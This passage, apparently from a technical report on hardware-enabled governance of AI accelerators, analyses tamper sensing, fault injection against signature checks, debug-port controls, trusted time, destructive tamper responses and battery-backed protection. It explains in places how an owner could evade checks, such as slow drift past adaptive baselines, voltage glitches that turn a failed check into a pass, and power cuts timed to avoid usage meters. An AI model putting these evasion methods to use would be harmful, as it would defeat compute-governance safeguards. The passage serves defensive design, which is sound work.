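If the device takes one reading per second, $\tau$ is roughly the number of seconds the baseline takes to catch up with a change. When the reading changes at a steady rate of $r$ per second, the baseline trails it by $r\tau$. The device raises an alarm only when that gap exceeds the threshold.

An attacker can therefore make a large change without an alarm by making it slowly. With a $\tau$ of one day and a threshold of 7.2 standard deviations, the reading can move by nearly 7.2 standard deviations a day without triggering the alarm. Losing one crossing in the capacitive cover changes the reading by about 54 standard deviations, so an attacker who could spread that change evenly would need about eight days. Extending $\tau$ to 30 days would lengthen the attack to about seven and a half months, but the baseline would then trail further behind ordinary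 drift and cause more false alarms.

Cutting a line changes the reading suddenly, so an attacker can't always spread the change over time. But the owner controls the coolant, the humidity and the workload, all of which can shift a reading. Holding unusual conditions for weeks would move the baseline, and returning to normal ones during the attack could then cancel part of the signal from the cut. Compensating for temperature and humidity makes this harder, provided the device measures both inside the boundary.

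A better defence is to keep the original reading $b_0$ as well and limit the total drift:

$$|b_t - b_0| \le D$$

For the capacitive cover, setting $D$ at 12.5 femtofarads would allow 25 standard deviations of normal ageing and still catch the loss of a crossing, even if it happened slowly. Smaller changes could still go unnoticed. The right value depends on how far undamaged sensors drift over their service life, which manufacturers would have to measure on many packages. A verifier could also compare packages that have shared a rack for years, since moisture and heat should affect them similarly, while drilling would affect only some.

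An adaptive baseline is easiest to exploit after storage. A package that has spent a year unplugged may give a different reading because its resin absorbed water, or because someone opened and repaired it, so it should not accept the new reading as its baseline at start-up. It could instead run warm for several days and measure again. Moisture effects should mostly disappear as the resin dries, while damage would remain. If the reading still differs from the old baseline, a new one should need outside approval, as re-enrolling a PUF does.

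## Power, clock and debug connections

Even an accelerator in a shell that nobody could open unnoticed would take its power, timing signals and data from a circuit board that the owner controls. *SoK*, by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, treats supply voltage, electromagnetic fields and reset lines as further inputs that an attacker can manipulate. Cryptography can't protect these inputs, because a power supply can't attach a digital signature to its voltage.

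### What crosses the edge

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group that publishes open hardware designs. Its *OCP Accelerator Module Base Specification* (2023), which AMD, Intel and Meta helped to write, lists every connection of a standard accelerator module. The module is a small board that carries an accelerator package and its voltage regulators, and it takes up to 1,000 watts at 44 to 59.5 volts. The regulators convert this to roughly 0.8 volts for the dies. Because they are outside the package, the owner can still access them when the tamper protection covers only the package.

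Not every signal in this table necessarily reaches the package directly, but a defender should assume that the owner can drive all of them.

| Crossing | Purpose | What the owner can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Main supply | Power for the dies | Voltage at the dies, and whether the chip runs at all |
| Reference clocks | Timing for links and internal clocks | Speed of any circuit or timer that follows them |
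| Resets and power-good signals | Orderly start-up | When and how often the chip starts |
| Power-reduction signals | Emergency limits on power | How fast the chip works |
| Management bus and serial port | Sensor readings, firmware updates | Any setting the chip accepts without a signature |
| JTAG and other debug signals | Copies of registers and memory | Potentially everything, if the port is open |
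| Manufacturing, test and recovery signals | Factory tests, repair of broken firmware | The mode in which the chip starts |
| Configuration pins and memory chips | Link layout, operating mode | Choices the chip reads at start-up |
| Links to the host and other accelerators | Data | Messages, unless the dies encrypt and authenticate them |
| Heat and electromagnetic fields | None | Errors in circuits they reach |

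The specification also reserves 15 optional test pins without defining what they do. A defender would have to find out from each manufacturer.

### How a brief error defeats a signature check

A digital circuit has to finish each step before the next tick of its clock. It works reliably only if

$$t_d < T$$

where $t_d$ is the delay through the slowest path and $T$ is the time between ticks. Lowering the voltage lengthens the delay, and speeding up the clock shortens the time available. In either case, the circuit may store a wrong value.

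*Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of GPUs running at reduced voltage, gives an approximate formula for the probability of such an error:

$$P_{\text{fault}} \approx e^{-\beta (V - V_{\min})}$$

Here $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{\min}$ the lowest stable voltage, and $\beta$ a constant that depends on the hardware. Each equal step down in voltage multiplies the probability of an error by the same factor. If a drop of 10 millivolts made errors ten times as likely, a drop of 30 millivolts would make them a thousand times as likely.

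Most errors don't help an attacker. In GPU workloads, they mainly cause small arithmetic inaccuracies, and larger errors may crash the chip. A signature check, however, reduces a long calculation to a single yes or no, so an attacker who can't forge the manufacturer's signature could still benefit from an error that turns a no into a yes. The chip would then run the owner's firmware with the same authority as the manufacturer's, and would continue to do so after the voltage returned to normal.

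### Four classes of fault

Supply faults require the least equipment, but they affect everything that shares the supply. The attacker may not have to touch the board. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks on Intel's SGX, a protected mode for programs, that misused the interfaces for adjusting the processor's voltage, some of which were open to software. *Lightning* (2021) describes a similar attack on a consumer NVIDIA GPU through its built-in voltage and frequency scaling. A governance design therefore needs fixed limits on the voltage and frequency that software can request, and the circuit that enforces them should be inside the package.

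Clock faults make a circuit run too fast or at irregular intervals. According to Islam and colleagues, recent research shows that disturbing the clock is enough to make an AI system give wrong answers or crash. Accelerators generate their own fast clocks, which makes these faults harder to cause, but those clocks usually still follow a reference signal from the board.

A coil near the chip can induce electromagnetic faults. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes them as less precise than laser faults, which require an opened chip. Still, in *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019), Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues used them to disturb the caches and the memory-management unit of a Broadcom processor individually.

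A metal lid is a good shield against such a coil. A field in metal falls to about 37% of its strength over each skin depth:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu_0}}$$

where $\rho$ is the metal's resistivity, $f$ the frequency and $\mu_0$ the magnetic constant. For copper at 100 megahertz, $\delta$ is about 6.5 micrometres, so hardly anything would get through a lid 2 millimetres thick. The substrate and the seam around the lid are weaker points, and a lidless package loses most of its shielding when a technician lifts the cold plate.

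Specialists disagree about how much of a threat temperature poses. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*, Mike Borza of Synopsys says that heat can make a chip unreliable and other attacks more predictable. Cooling can preserve the contents of memory long enough for someone to read them after a power cut. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida is less worried, because heat builds up slowly and is hard to tie to one place on a chip. His objection is mostly to heat as a way to learn secrets, so it doesn't rule out using heat to cause errors, as Borza describes.

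### Results on processors and GPUs

| Target | Class of fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Tegra X2, a processor with a built-in GPU | Supply | Reopened a disabled factory bootloader and exposed keys |
| Xbox One security processor | Supply | Full control of start-up |
| Xbox 360 processor | Reset signal | Modified software passed the start-up check |
| Consumer NVIDIA GPU | Its own voltage and frequency settings | Crashes or wrong results |
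| Broadcom BCM2837 processor | Electromagnetic | Errors in chosen parts of the memory system |

The Tegra X2 result is the closest to an accelerator's root of trust. Carmakers used the chip in driver-assistance and entertainment systems. NVIDIA had disabled the factory bootloader with fuses, but Bittner and colleagues used a fault to make it available again, then extracted the keys that protect later firmware. They warn that a device added to the board could repeat the fault at every start. NVIDIA confirmed that faults affected this chip and earlier ones, and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

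The Xbox One shows that a lack of known attacks is weak evidence of security. Its designers had disabled the debug ports, added random delays, isolated memory in hardware and required two signatures. In 2025, Harrison and colleagues still cited it as a console with no known attack of this kind. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke it in 2026, after about 12 years. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) relays Gaasedelen's view that nobody can patch the flaw because it is in the silicon.

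Fault-injection research is moving towards AI hardware. *EM-Fault It Yourself* (2022) describes equipment for desktop and server hardware, and *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) examines a small AI accelerator. In *FATCAT* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues corrupted the outputs of AI models on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, whose memory is outside the processor package.

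There seems to be no published fault attack on a data-centre accelerator, although such work may exist. An accelerator's power supply is much harder to disturb precisely than a games console's, because it carries over a thousand amperes. But the accelerator's root of trust is a small processor that checks signatures in much the same way as processors that fault attacks have defeated. Islam and colleagues note that AI accelerators have no standard platform for security testing, so buyers can't easily compare manufacturers' protections.

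### Reading secrets through the supply

These connections can also leak information. A chip's current depends slightly on the data it processes, so an attacker who records the current during many operations with one key may be able to work out the key. Mitard and colleagues used an impedance method to read stored bits directly from FPGAs with the lid still on.

On an accelerator, one bit would have a tiny effect compared with the whole die, which makes both methods harder. This difference in size would help less if the root of trust had its own supply pins. Harrison and colleagues recommend changing keys often and using long-lived keys only in response to signed requests that nobody can replay. That limits how many measurements an attacker can collect, but it doesn't protect against a method that reads a stored key directly.

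### Voltage and clock monitors

A voltage monitor stops the chip when the supply voltage leaves a permitted range. A clock monitor can count the ticks of an internal oscillator between two ticks of the external clock. If the count changes too much, somebody may be tampering with the clock.

Neither kind protected the FPGAs that Mitard and colleagues froze with a very fast voltage drop. Harrison and colleagues describe successful voltage faults on several common microcontrollers, including some whose makers had advertised their low-voltage detectors as protection. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one supply monitor another, so the monitor doesn't fail together with the supply it checks. Bittner and colleagues think this is promising but warn that some disturbances may cause errors without triggering a particular detector.

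An accelerator's normal power peaks cause voltage dips, so a monitor on the main supply needs a wide permitted voltage range. OCP's specification requires systems to tolerate short peaks of up to twice the rated power. A separate, quieter supply for the root of trust would allow a narrower range. However, Saß and colleagues located circuits by varying one supply at a time, so a separate supply that the owner can reach also helps an attacker find the root of trust.

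A power failure, like a failed coolant pump, could trigger thousands of monitors at once, so a voltage alarm should normally cause only a restart.

### Capacitors and regulators inside the package

Designers place decoupling capacitors near a chip to supply charge when its current changes suddenly. The capacitors also smooth out disturbances from the board. Together with the inductance $L$ of the path into the package, a capacitance $C$ acts as a filter that weakens changes faster than about

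$$f_0 = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

With 10 picohenries of inductance and 10 microfarads of capacitance, $f_0$ is about 16 megahertz. An ideal filter would pass only about 1% of a disturbance at ten times that frequency. Ten times as much capacitance would lower $f_0$ to about 5 megahertz. Slower disturbances still reach the dies, but they give a monitor more time to react. Capacitors are therefore useful against the fast voltage drops that monitors tend to miss.

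The location of the capacitors matters a great deal. After learning of the Tegra X2 attack, NVIDIA suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough resin and metal shields, and building capacitance into the board. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants only one device could move the chip to a custom board without these protections, but capacitors inside a sealed package would move with the chip.

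Regulators inside the package would give more protection, because the owner could no longer set the dies' voltage directly. They would also reduce the current crossing the package's edge. At 12 volts, 1,000 watts takes about 83 amperes, one-fifteenth of the current at 0.8 volts. The substrate would then need fewer power connections, leaving fewer gaps in a tamper mesh.

The drawback is that the regulators would add heat to a package that is already hard to cool. If they were 90% efficient and supplied Rubin's 2,300 watts, they would add about 256 watts. A small regulator just for the root of trust would add very little heat. It would also solve the problem posed by Saß and colleagues' method, because the owner couldn't vary the root of trust's supply separately. Bittner and colleagues note that electromagnetic faults are still possible with internal regulators, so the package would still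 need shielding or field sensors. Horvath and colleagues recommend both around memory interfaces, along with checks on model weights in memory.

### Repeated checks and random delays

A chip can check a signature several times and proceed only if every result agrees. It can also represent yes and no as long, very different bit patterns, so a single wrong bit doesn't turn one into the other. Random delays between the checks make it difficult to disturb all of them.

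If an attempt defeats one check with probability $p$, and the checks fail independently, an attacker facing $k$ checks needs on average

$$N = \frac{1}{p^k}$$

attempts. Suppose that $p$ is 1%. Two checks then require 10,000 attempts, which take less than three hours at one per second. Four checks require 100 million, or more than three years. Accelerators seldom restart, so a designer could also impose a one-minute wait at each start. The two figures would become about a week and 190 years.

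These numbers are optimistic. An owner who tried 1,000 accelerators in parallel could expect to break one in about ten weeks instead of 190 years. One success matters most if it exposes a secret that other accelerators share. A single long disturbance might also defeat several checks, and the wait depends on a clock and a circuit that a fault could affect.

On the Xbox 360, removing some of the signals that attackers used for timing didn't stop them. Microsoft stopped them in the final version by combining random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset signal. The Xbox One also had random delays, but attackers eventually broke its security.

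### Debug ports and the mode setting

JTAG is a standard port that engineers use to test chips and read their registers during development, but it is a security risk afterwards. OCP's specification requires makers to disable intrusive debugging for remote users, and says that only physical access or a cryptographic token should re-enable it. The physical-access exception is reasonable when the owner is trusted. In governance, however, the owner is the party under suspicion, and the exception would let them re-enable debugging.

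To authenticate a debug session, the chip could generate a random number for the manufacturer to sign together with the chip's identity. The chip would then erase its working keys and memory before opening the debug port, which would stay open only until the next restart. Later attestation reports should record that someone opened the port. A stolen signing key would still open the port on every chip that accepts that key, so a treaty might require signatures from both sides.

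NVIDIA's confidential mode closes most of these routes. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable JTAG in that mode and restrict the management bus to anonymous information about the card's health. The GPUs also disable performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, except in a separate developer mode.

The setting that selects confidential mode is in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip outside the die. A change takes effect only after a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so an operator can't switch protection off and read a customer's data. An owner who wants to tamper with a usage meter doesn't need that data and can restart the GPU in ordinary mode. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said publicly what JTAG can reach in that mode, though fuses may well restrict it there too.

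The die could instead treat the EEPROM setting as a request and check it against fuses that set a minimum level of protection for every mode. The Tegra X2 shows that this check needs as much care as a signature check, because the fuses only help if the chip reads them correctly.

Security chips on the board create a similar dependency. Harrison and colleagues describe attacks on trusted platform modules, separate chips that record which software a computer has started. An attacker who reset the module separately from the processor could make the module's records show software that wasn't running. An external root-of-trust chip beside an accelerator could have the same weakness unless the two chips authenticate each other and agree on when they last restarted.

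Sensor readings also need protection. In Semiconductor Engineering's panel, Mohit Arora of Synaptics warned that attackers can easily interfere with the temperature data that chiplets exchange. False data could cause errors in a tamper sensor that corrects its readings for temperature.

### Faults that stop the chip

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service, including cutting the GPU's power, from the attacks their design covers. This exclusion makes sense for confidential computing, because a GPU reset destroys the session keys and so keeps the customer's data secret. Many such failures are also acceptable for governance, since an owner who stops an accelerator also stops the work that a rule is meant to limit, but some functions must survive an interruption.

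| Function | Chip stops | Fault changes a result | Trusted time is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The verifier notices a missing report | False report or exposed key | Little harm if the verifier supplies a new random number |
| Licence check | No work runs | Forbidden work runs | An expired licence may look valid |
| Usage meter | The latest count may disappear | The count is too low | The chip can't enforce monthly limits |
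| Tamper record | Detection pauses | An alarm disappears | The length of the pause is unknown |

Faults that expose a secret do the most lasting damage, because restarting the chip can clear a wrong licence decision but can't make a copied key secret again. With some signature methods, a single faulty signature can reveal the private key, so a chip should verify each signature before releasing it.

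A usage meter can undercount even if nobody corrupts it. If it saves its count every ten minutes, an owner could cut the power just before each save and compute without adding to the total. The meter should instead record each block of computation before it runs, so that an interruption uses up part of the owner's allowance. The record can't sit unprotected in an outside memory chip, because the owner could restore an old copy. Fuses on the die can't be restored this way because they only change in one direction. Recording one step a day for five years would take 1,826 of them.

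### Trusted time

An accelerator can measure time by counting ticks of the board's reference clock, but the owner can slow that clock. Running it 1% slow would add about seven hours to a 30-day licence. An internal oscillator is harder to manipulate, but its speed changes with voltage and temperature, and a 2% error would amount to about 14 hours over the same period. Both counts stop when the power is off, so an owner could store an accelerator for a year and then use it with a licence that should have expired.

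Getting a signed time from an outside server would solve most of this. The package sends a new random number to the server, which signs it together with the current time. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply, but the owner can still delay a new one. If the package rejects replies that take more than 10 seconds, as measured by its internal oscillator, its clock starts no more than about 10 seconds behind. With weekly updates and an oscillator accurate to 2%, the clock's error would stay below about three and a half hours.

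After any loss of power, the package has to treat the time as unknown and refuse time-limited licences until it receives a new reply containing the signed time. The operator of a data centre deliberately cut off from outside networks would need another trusted way to deliver the signed time. Allowances measured in operations, like those in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoid part of the problem because they need no clock. But they can't enforce an expiry date, so an owner could keep an unused allowance for as long as the accelerator stayed powered.

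## Tamper response with and without power

Once a sensor detects a break-in, the device can erase its secrets, disable itself or alert someone outside. These responses serve different aims, but all are easier to arrange in a running accelerator than in one that has been unplugged in a warehouse for months.

### Three aims and their responses

| Aim | Response | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
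| Protect secrets | Erase keys and memory | The dies can still compute |
| Stop future use | Disable the compute dies | Secrets may survive in a dead chip |
| Inform others | Stop sending an expected signal | Nothing changes until someone acts |

Erasing a key takes very little time or energy, especially if the key is in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Wiping the HBM is much harder. Overwriting Rubin's 288 gigabytes at 22 terabytes per second would take about 13 milliseconds and, at 3.5 picojoules per bit, about 8 joules. An attacker could prevent the overwrite by cutting the power first.

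A drill advancing at 1 millimetre per second moves only 0.04 millimetres during one 38-millisecond scan of the capacitive cover built by Immler and colleagues, so speed is less critical against mechanical tools. A sudden voltage drop is harder to counter. Mitard and colleagues used one to freeze the erasing circuit before it could act. A small capacitor inside the package could power that circuit long enough to finish erasing.

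Some responses are reversible. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a circuit from Columbia University that detects a probe on the wires between a processor and its memory and can then signal the processor to start encrypting that traffic. An accelerator that encrypted its HBM traffic only after an alarm would avoid most of the slowdown from encryption, although it would still need the encryption circuits.

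A tamper response that destroys hardware creates a new risk, because an attacker could trigger it deliberately. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) requires that nobody be able to do this maliciously at scale. A rival who could send a false alarm to a whole cluster, or chill its coolant below the sensors' limit, might destroy thousands of accelerators without touching them.

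### When the expected signal stops

An alarm message is easy to block, because the owner controls the network. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal instead, so that inspectors can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. The device would sign each signal together with a new random number from the verifier. If the tamper response erases the signing key before an attacker can copy it, the signals stop automatically.

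An accelerator can also go silent for many innocent reasons. If 1% of a 16,000-accelerator cluster were out of service at any time, 160 would be silent, so inspectors would need to allow time for repairs. With daily signals, a three-day grace period and a week to arrange a visit, an owner could use a modified accelerator for about 11 days before anyone inspected it.

A licence can shorten this period without a visit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The proposed security blocks therefore stop the chip unless they keep receiving permission. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of any accelerator that had missed its signals.

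### Ways to disable an accelerator

The simplest tamper response is to erase a key that the accelerator needs to start. According to the installation manual for IBM's 4769 cryptographic coprocessor (IBM, 2021), any tamper alarm, even an accidental one, erases a certified device key held in battery-backed memory and leaves the coprocessor permanently inoperable. Its circuits remain intact, though, so in an accelerator this method would work only if the owner could not bypass the start-up check or obtain unencrypted firmware.

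*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests deleting the calibration constants that a chip's input and output circuits need. Other proposed responses would damage the silicon itself.

**Charged capacitors.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, apply a destructive voltage to critical circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it doesn't require changes to the main die. Moore reports a small-scale version from the University of Vermont and Marvell, in which a chip destroys the circuits that generate its PUF key by applying 2.5 volts to transistors built for less than 1 volt. The higher voltage breaks down their insulation, and the extra current displaces metal in the wiring. A whole compute die would be harder to destroy because it would draw a very large current until something failed.

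**Antifuse bits.** An antifuse is an open circuit until a high voltage permanently connects it. Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of them through the accelerator, next to circuits such as multipliers that stop working once the nearby bit is set. Setting more bits takes more stored energy. Suppose each bit takes 5 volts at 1 milliampere for 10 microseconds, or 50 nanojoules. A million bits then need 50 millijoules, roughly what a 700-microfarad capacitor holds at 12 volts, and setting them a thousand at a time takes 10 milliseconds. A thousand bits need only a 0.7-microfarad capacitor, which would fit easily in a package.

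Fewer bits are also easier to repair. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could repair them quickly. At one repair per second, a thousand bits would take 17 minutes and a million would take nearly 12 days. Placing the antifuses deep in the chip would slow repair further. An attacker might instead disable the high-voltage source before triggering an alarm. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes this weakness for antifuses in general. Several separate capacitors close to the bits would make the source harder to disable.

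Nanothermite is a reactive mixture of very fine particles that burns fast and hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on module that uses a printed nanothermite composite to destroy a memory chip. The reaction takes less than 1 millisecond, and the chip needs no special design. Earlier self-destroying electronics were far too slow for tamper response. *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips* reports that they could take from minutes to days.

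Interest so far has mainly been in protecting stored data. *Research on Insurance Method for Energetic Materials on Information Self-Destruction Chips* mentions a US military research programme that began in 2013 and a German electronics programme that received more than €25 million in 2020.

About 400 milligrams of such a composite can destroy a silicon chip of around 120 cubic millimetres. Rubin's two compute dies total roughly 1,100 cubic millimetres, so at the same ratio they would need about 3.7 grams, and a hall of 16,000 accelerators would contain nearly 60 kilograms. At a typical 4 kilojoules per gram, each package would release about 15 kilojoules. Rubin normally produces that much heat in under seven seconds, so the danger comes from releasing it almost at once. *Nanoenergetic Materials*, a review of the field, notes that the reaction also produces gas. A single false alarm could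 rupture a cold plate and spill coolant over neighbouring accelerators.

Even before any alarm, a 50-micrometre layer of the material with a thermal conductivity of 1 W/m·K, spread over the compute dies, would make them about 72 °C hotter. The material would therefore have to cover only a small, cool area. It would also have to survive soldering without igniting.

| Method | What it needs | Speed | Hazard in a data hall | Demonstrated on |
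|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a start-up key | Volatile memory and a small energy reserve | Probably microseconds | None | Commercial security modules |
| Overvoltage | Charged capacitors with a path to the die | No figure for a large die | Small | PUF circuits |
| Antifuse bits | Changes to the compute die and a high-voltage source | About 10 ms for a million bits, as estimated above | Very small | No accelerator |
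| Reactive material | A layer on the chip, an igniter and a capacitor | Under 1 ms to about 1 s | Heat, gas and coolant leaks | Memory chips and small silicon chips |

No one seems to have publicly demonstrated any of these methods on a data-centre accelerator. Ansari likewise ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 governance mechanisms he reviews. For a new accelerator, erasing a start-up key and then setting antifuses looks like the best combination. The key should be erased first because an attacker might still be able to read secrets from a disabled chip.

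### The unpowered package

Active sensors stop working when they lose power. An accelerator may spend months in transit and storage between the packaging plant and its first rack, and it may later sit in a repair shop or with a second-hand dealer. An attacker can use any of these periods to work on the package undisturbed.

Destructive methods that need energy also eventually stop working after someone unplugs the accelerator, because a capacitor charged during normal operation slowly leaks. Petrie and colleagues therefore want a battery to keep the sensors running. They also want the loss of that battery to trigger the tamper response, with the device using its last stored energy to disable itself.

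### How long a battery lasts

Suppose the sensors and key memory draw 10 microamperes from a cell of 1,000 milliampere-hours. The cell lasts

$$t = \frac{1000\ \text{mAh}}{0.01\ \text{mA}} = 100{,}000\ \text{hours} \approx 11.4\ \text{years}$$

Lithium cells also discharge on their own. A loss of 1% a year would reduce the lifetime to about 10 years, the same as the expected battery life that Thales' *Hardware Reference* lists for one of its security modules. Heat speeds up self-discharge. If the loss doubled with every 10 °C rise, a cell that lost 1% a year at 20 °C would lose 16% a year at 60 °C and last about four years. The main supply can power the sensors while the accelerator is running, but the cell still discharges on its own.

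The measuring circuit for Immler and colleagues' cover uses 0.6 watts, so a battery limited to an average of 10 microamperes at 3 volts allows only one scan about every 13 minutes, which might give an attacker enough time to get in and cut the erasing circuit. A resistive mesh takes less power to measure. Applying 3 volts to the 360-ohm example mesh for 100 microseconds every second draws less than 1 microampere on average, not counting the electronics. A package could therefore use a simple mesh while unplugged and a more sensitive one while running.

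### Where the cell could go

IBM's coprocessor uses two CR2477 coin cells, each about 24 millimetres across and 7.7 millimetres high, which is taller than a typical accelerator package. Even if a manufacturer could flatten one cell to 1 millimetre without losing capacity, it would cover more than half of an 80-millimetre square package, where the dies and memory stacks already take up much of the space. Thales' *Replacing the SafeNet Luna PCIe HSM Battery* describes a larger cell, measuring 33.5 by 14.55 millimetres.

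The heat of soldering rules out an ordinary battery cell inside the package. IBM warns against heating its batteries above 100 °C, but a server maker heats the package to around 245 °C to solder it to a board. A heat-resistant cell of 5 milliampere-hours might fit, but it would last only three weeks supplying 10 microamperes.

That leaves the circuit board as the place for the battery. Putting it there, outside the tamper boundary, is less risky than it sounds, because disconnecting it triggers the response and leaving it connected keeps the sensors running. IBM's *POWER7 information* warns that any short circuit in the battery wiring of the older 4764 coprocessor causes a tamper event. The package still needs its own capacitor to finish the erasure if the voltage suddenly collapses.

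A board battery can't power a package that hasn't been mounted yet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests supplying power throughout shipment, which a powered shipping tray could do. Each package would use about 22 milliampere-hours in three months, so a 1,000 milliampere-hour cell could supply around 46 packages for that long. Vibration might briefly break a contact, but a 100-microfarad capacitor in the package could power the sensors for about 10 seconds if they tolerated a drop of 1 volt.

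### What happens when the battery dies

IBM's and Thales' modules respond differently to a dead battery. IBM's module issues a warning below 2.75 volts and treats its batteries as dead below 2.0 volts. If it loses battery power, it loses its device key and never works again. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM 7 Battery* gives the same warning threshold. Below 2.5 volts, the Thales module enters a tampered state, but it can resume work with a new battery.

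Thales' rule suits customers who want to protect their own keys, but an accelerator's owner could exploit it by letting the battery run down, modifying the package and fitting a new battery. IBM's rule prevents this, though it would also destroy a working accelerator whenever its battery was neglected. If one battery in a thousand failed early each year, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would lose 16 a year, far more than the limit of one false shutdown per 100,000 packages considered earlier.

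To replace an IBM card's batteries, a technician first powers the card through a USB cable, then changes both cells. Removing either cell without backup power can erase the protected memory, so the second cell is apparently not a spare. An accelerator would need a similar backup connection whenever a technician moved its package to another board. Thales warns that merely removing its SafeNet card from the host computer causes a tamper event. For governance, such an event could be a useful record that somebody had moved the accelerator, provided it didn't destroy anything.

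### Shipping and storage

IBM ships its coprocessors from the factory with their batteries active and tamper sensors on, so powered shipping has a commercial precedent, though under strict conditions.

| | Temperature | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 5 to 40 °C | 8 to 85% |
| Storage | 1 to 60 °C | 5 to 80% |
| Shipping | −34 to 60 °C | 5 to 100% |

IBM recommends shipping the card in its original box, with foam, a drying agent and bags of gel that slow temperature changes. It gives the same advice for a card left in a parked vehicle or an aircraft's cargo hold. These precautions are manageable for a few specialised cards, but would be harder to enforce at every freight company and warehouse handling 100,000 accelerators.

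The card has no X-ray sensor, so routine security screening shouldn't trigger an alarm. X-raying the card to plan an attack wouldn't trigger one either.

Seals and custody records need no power. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. They note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could secretly defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. Seals are therefore more useful against large-scale evasion of a rule than against the theft of one key.

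The "all OK" signals could also help here, because the gap between two consecutive signals from an accelerator limits how long an attacker could have worked on it. An authority might accept a two-day gap for a repair but require an inspection after a six-month gap.

| Protection | How long it lasts | Response during a break-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in the package | About three weeks for a 5 mAh cell | Yes | Heat and lack of space |
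| Battery on the board | Up to about 10 years | Yes | Early battery failure, and moving the package |
| Stored charge | Seconds | Only enough to finish erasing | Leakage |
| PUF at next power-on | No fixed limit | No | Careful repair |
| Seals and custody records | As long as the records are reliable | No | Forged seals and missing records |

A capacitor can't replace a battery for long periods. Supplying 10 microamperes for 30 days with a 1-volt drop would take about 26 farads, even without leakage.

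### Whether power-on checks are enough

Given these difficulties, a PUF that the device checks at its next start-up is attractive. Relying on it assumes that an attacker gains nothing from an unpowered package and that any damage will show once power returns, but both assumptions have weaknesses.

An attacker may repair the damage before the check. In the drilling tests described earlier, a careful repair left only eight of the cover's 128 cells wrong, and an attacker can spend months repairing an unpowered package. The check is also less sensitive after a year in a warehouse, because the device has only old readings to compare with and must allow for ageing and moisture. With the drift limit suggested earlier for the capacitive cover, a change would have to be about three times as large as in a running device to be detected.

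Some secrets are also readable with the power off. The H100's identity key is stored in fuses, whose state is physical and permanent. Moore reports that the Vermont team built its self-destructing PUF after other researchers had used a scanning electron microscope to clone PUFs based on memory cells. An attacker who copied an identity key this way could ruin the package and never switch it on again, so the start-up check would never run. The attacker could then use the copied key to keep producing "all OK" signals.

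A designer can avoid this by deriving the identity key from the enclosure PUF, or by keeping it in battery-backed memory. Fuses could still hold public keys and version numbers, which do not need to be secret.

The HBM is a smaller problem because its contents fade without power, but cooling slows this down. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory that destroys its own contents whenever the power comes on, using two small changes to the circuits that normally refresh the data. This requires no outside command that an attacker could block, but it depends on the circuit that detects power-on. That circuit responds to any rise in voltage from zero, so an attacker can't avoid triggering it by running the memory at a low voltage. It would not respond if the attacker kept some voltage on the memory throughout.

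A power-on check can therefore be enough for an accelerator that stores no readable secrets and, like the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, can't resume work without a new licence. Before issuing one, the authority could require the PUF-signed report suggested earlier, and an inspection if the accelerator hadn't reported for too long. The main remaining weakness would be damage repaired before the check runs. Researchers could measure this weakness by storing a batch of enrolled packages for six months, having a skilled team open and repair half of them, and counting how many of those the power-on check caught.

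## FIPS 140-3 physical security levels applied to a package

A government would probably want an independent laboratory to test the design of a sealed package before relying on it. The obvious model is FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a similar process could certify the guarantee processor. An accelerator package could probably meet the physical requirements of the lower levels with modest changes. The highest level would be much harder to meet, and even meeting it wouldn't show that the package enforces a rule correctly.

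### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

A cryptographic module is a set of hardware, firmware or software that encrypts data, signs messages or handles keys. Its maker chooses the module's boundary, an accredited laboratory tests what is inside, and a programme run by the US standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart issues the certificate. A module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each of several areas, including physical security, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A module with an overall Level 2 may therefore have a higher level for physical security.

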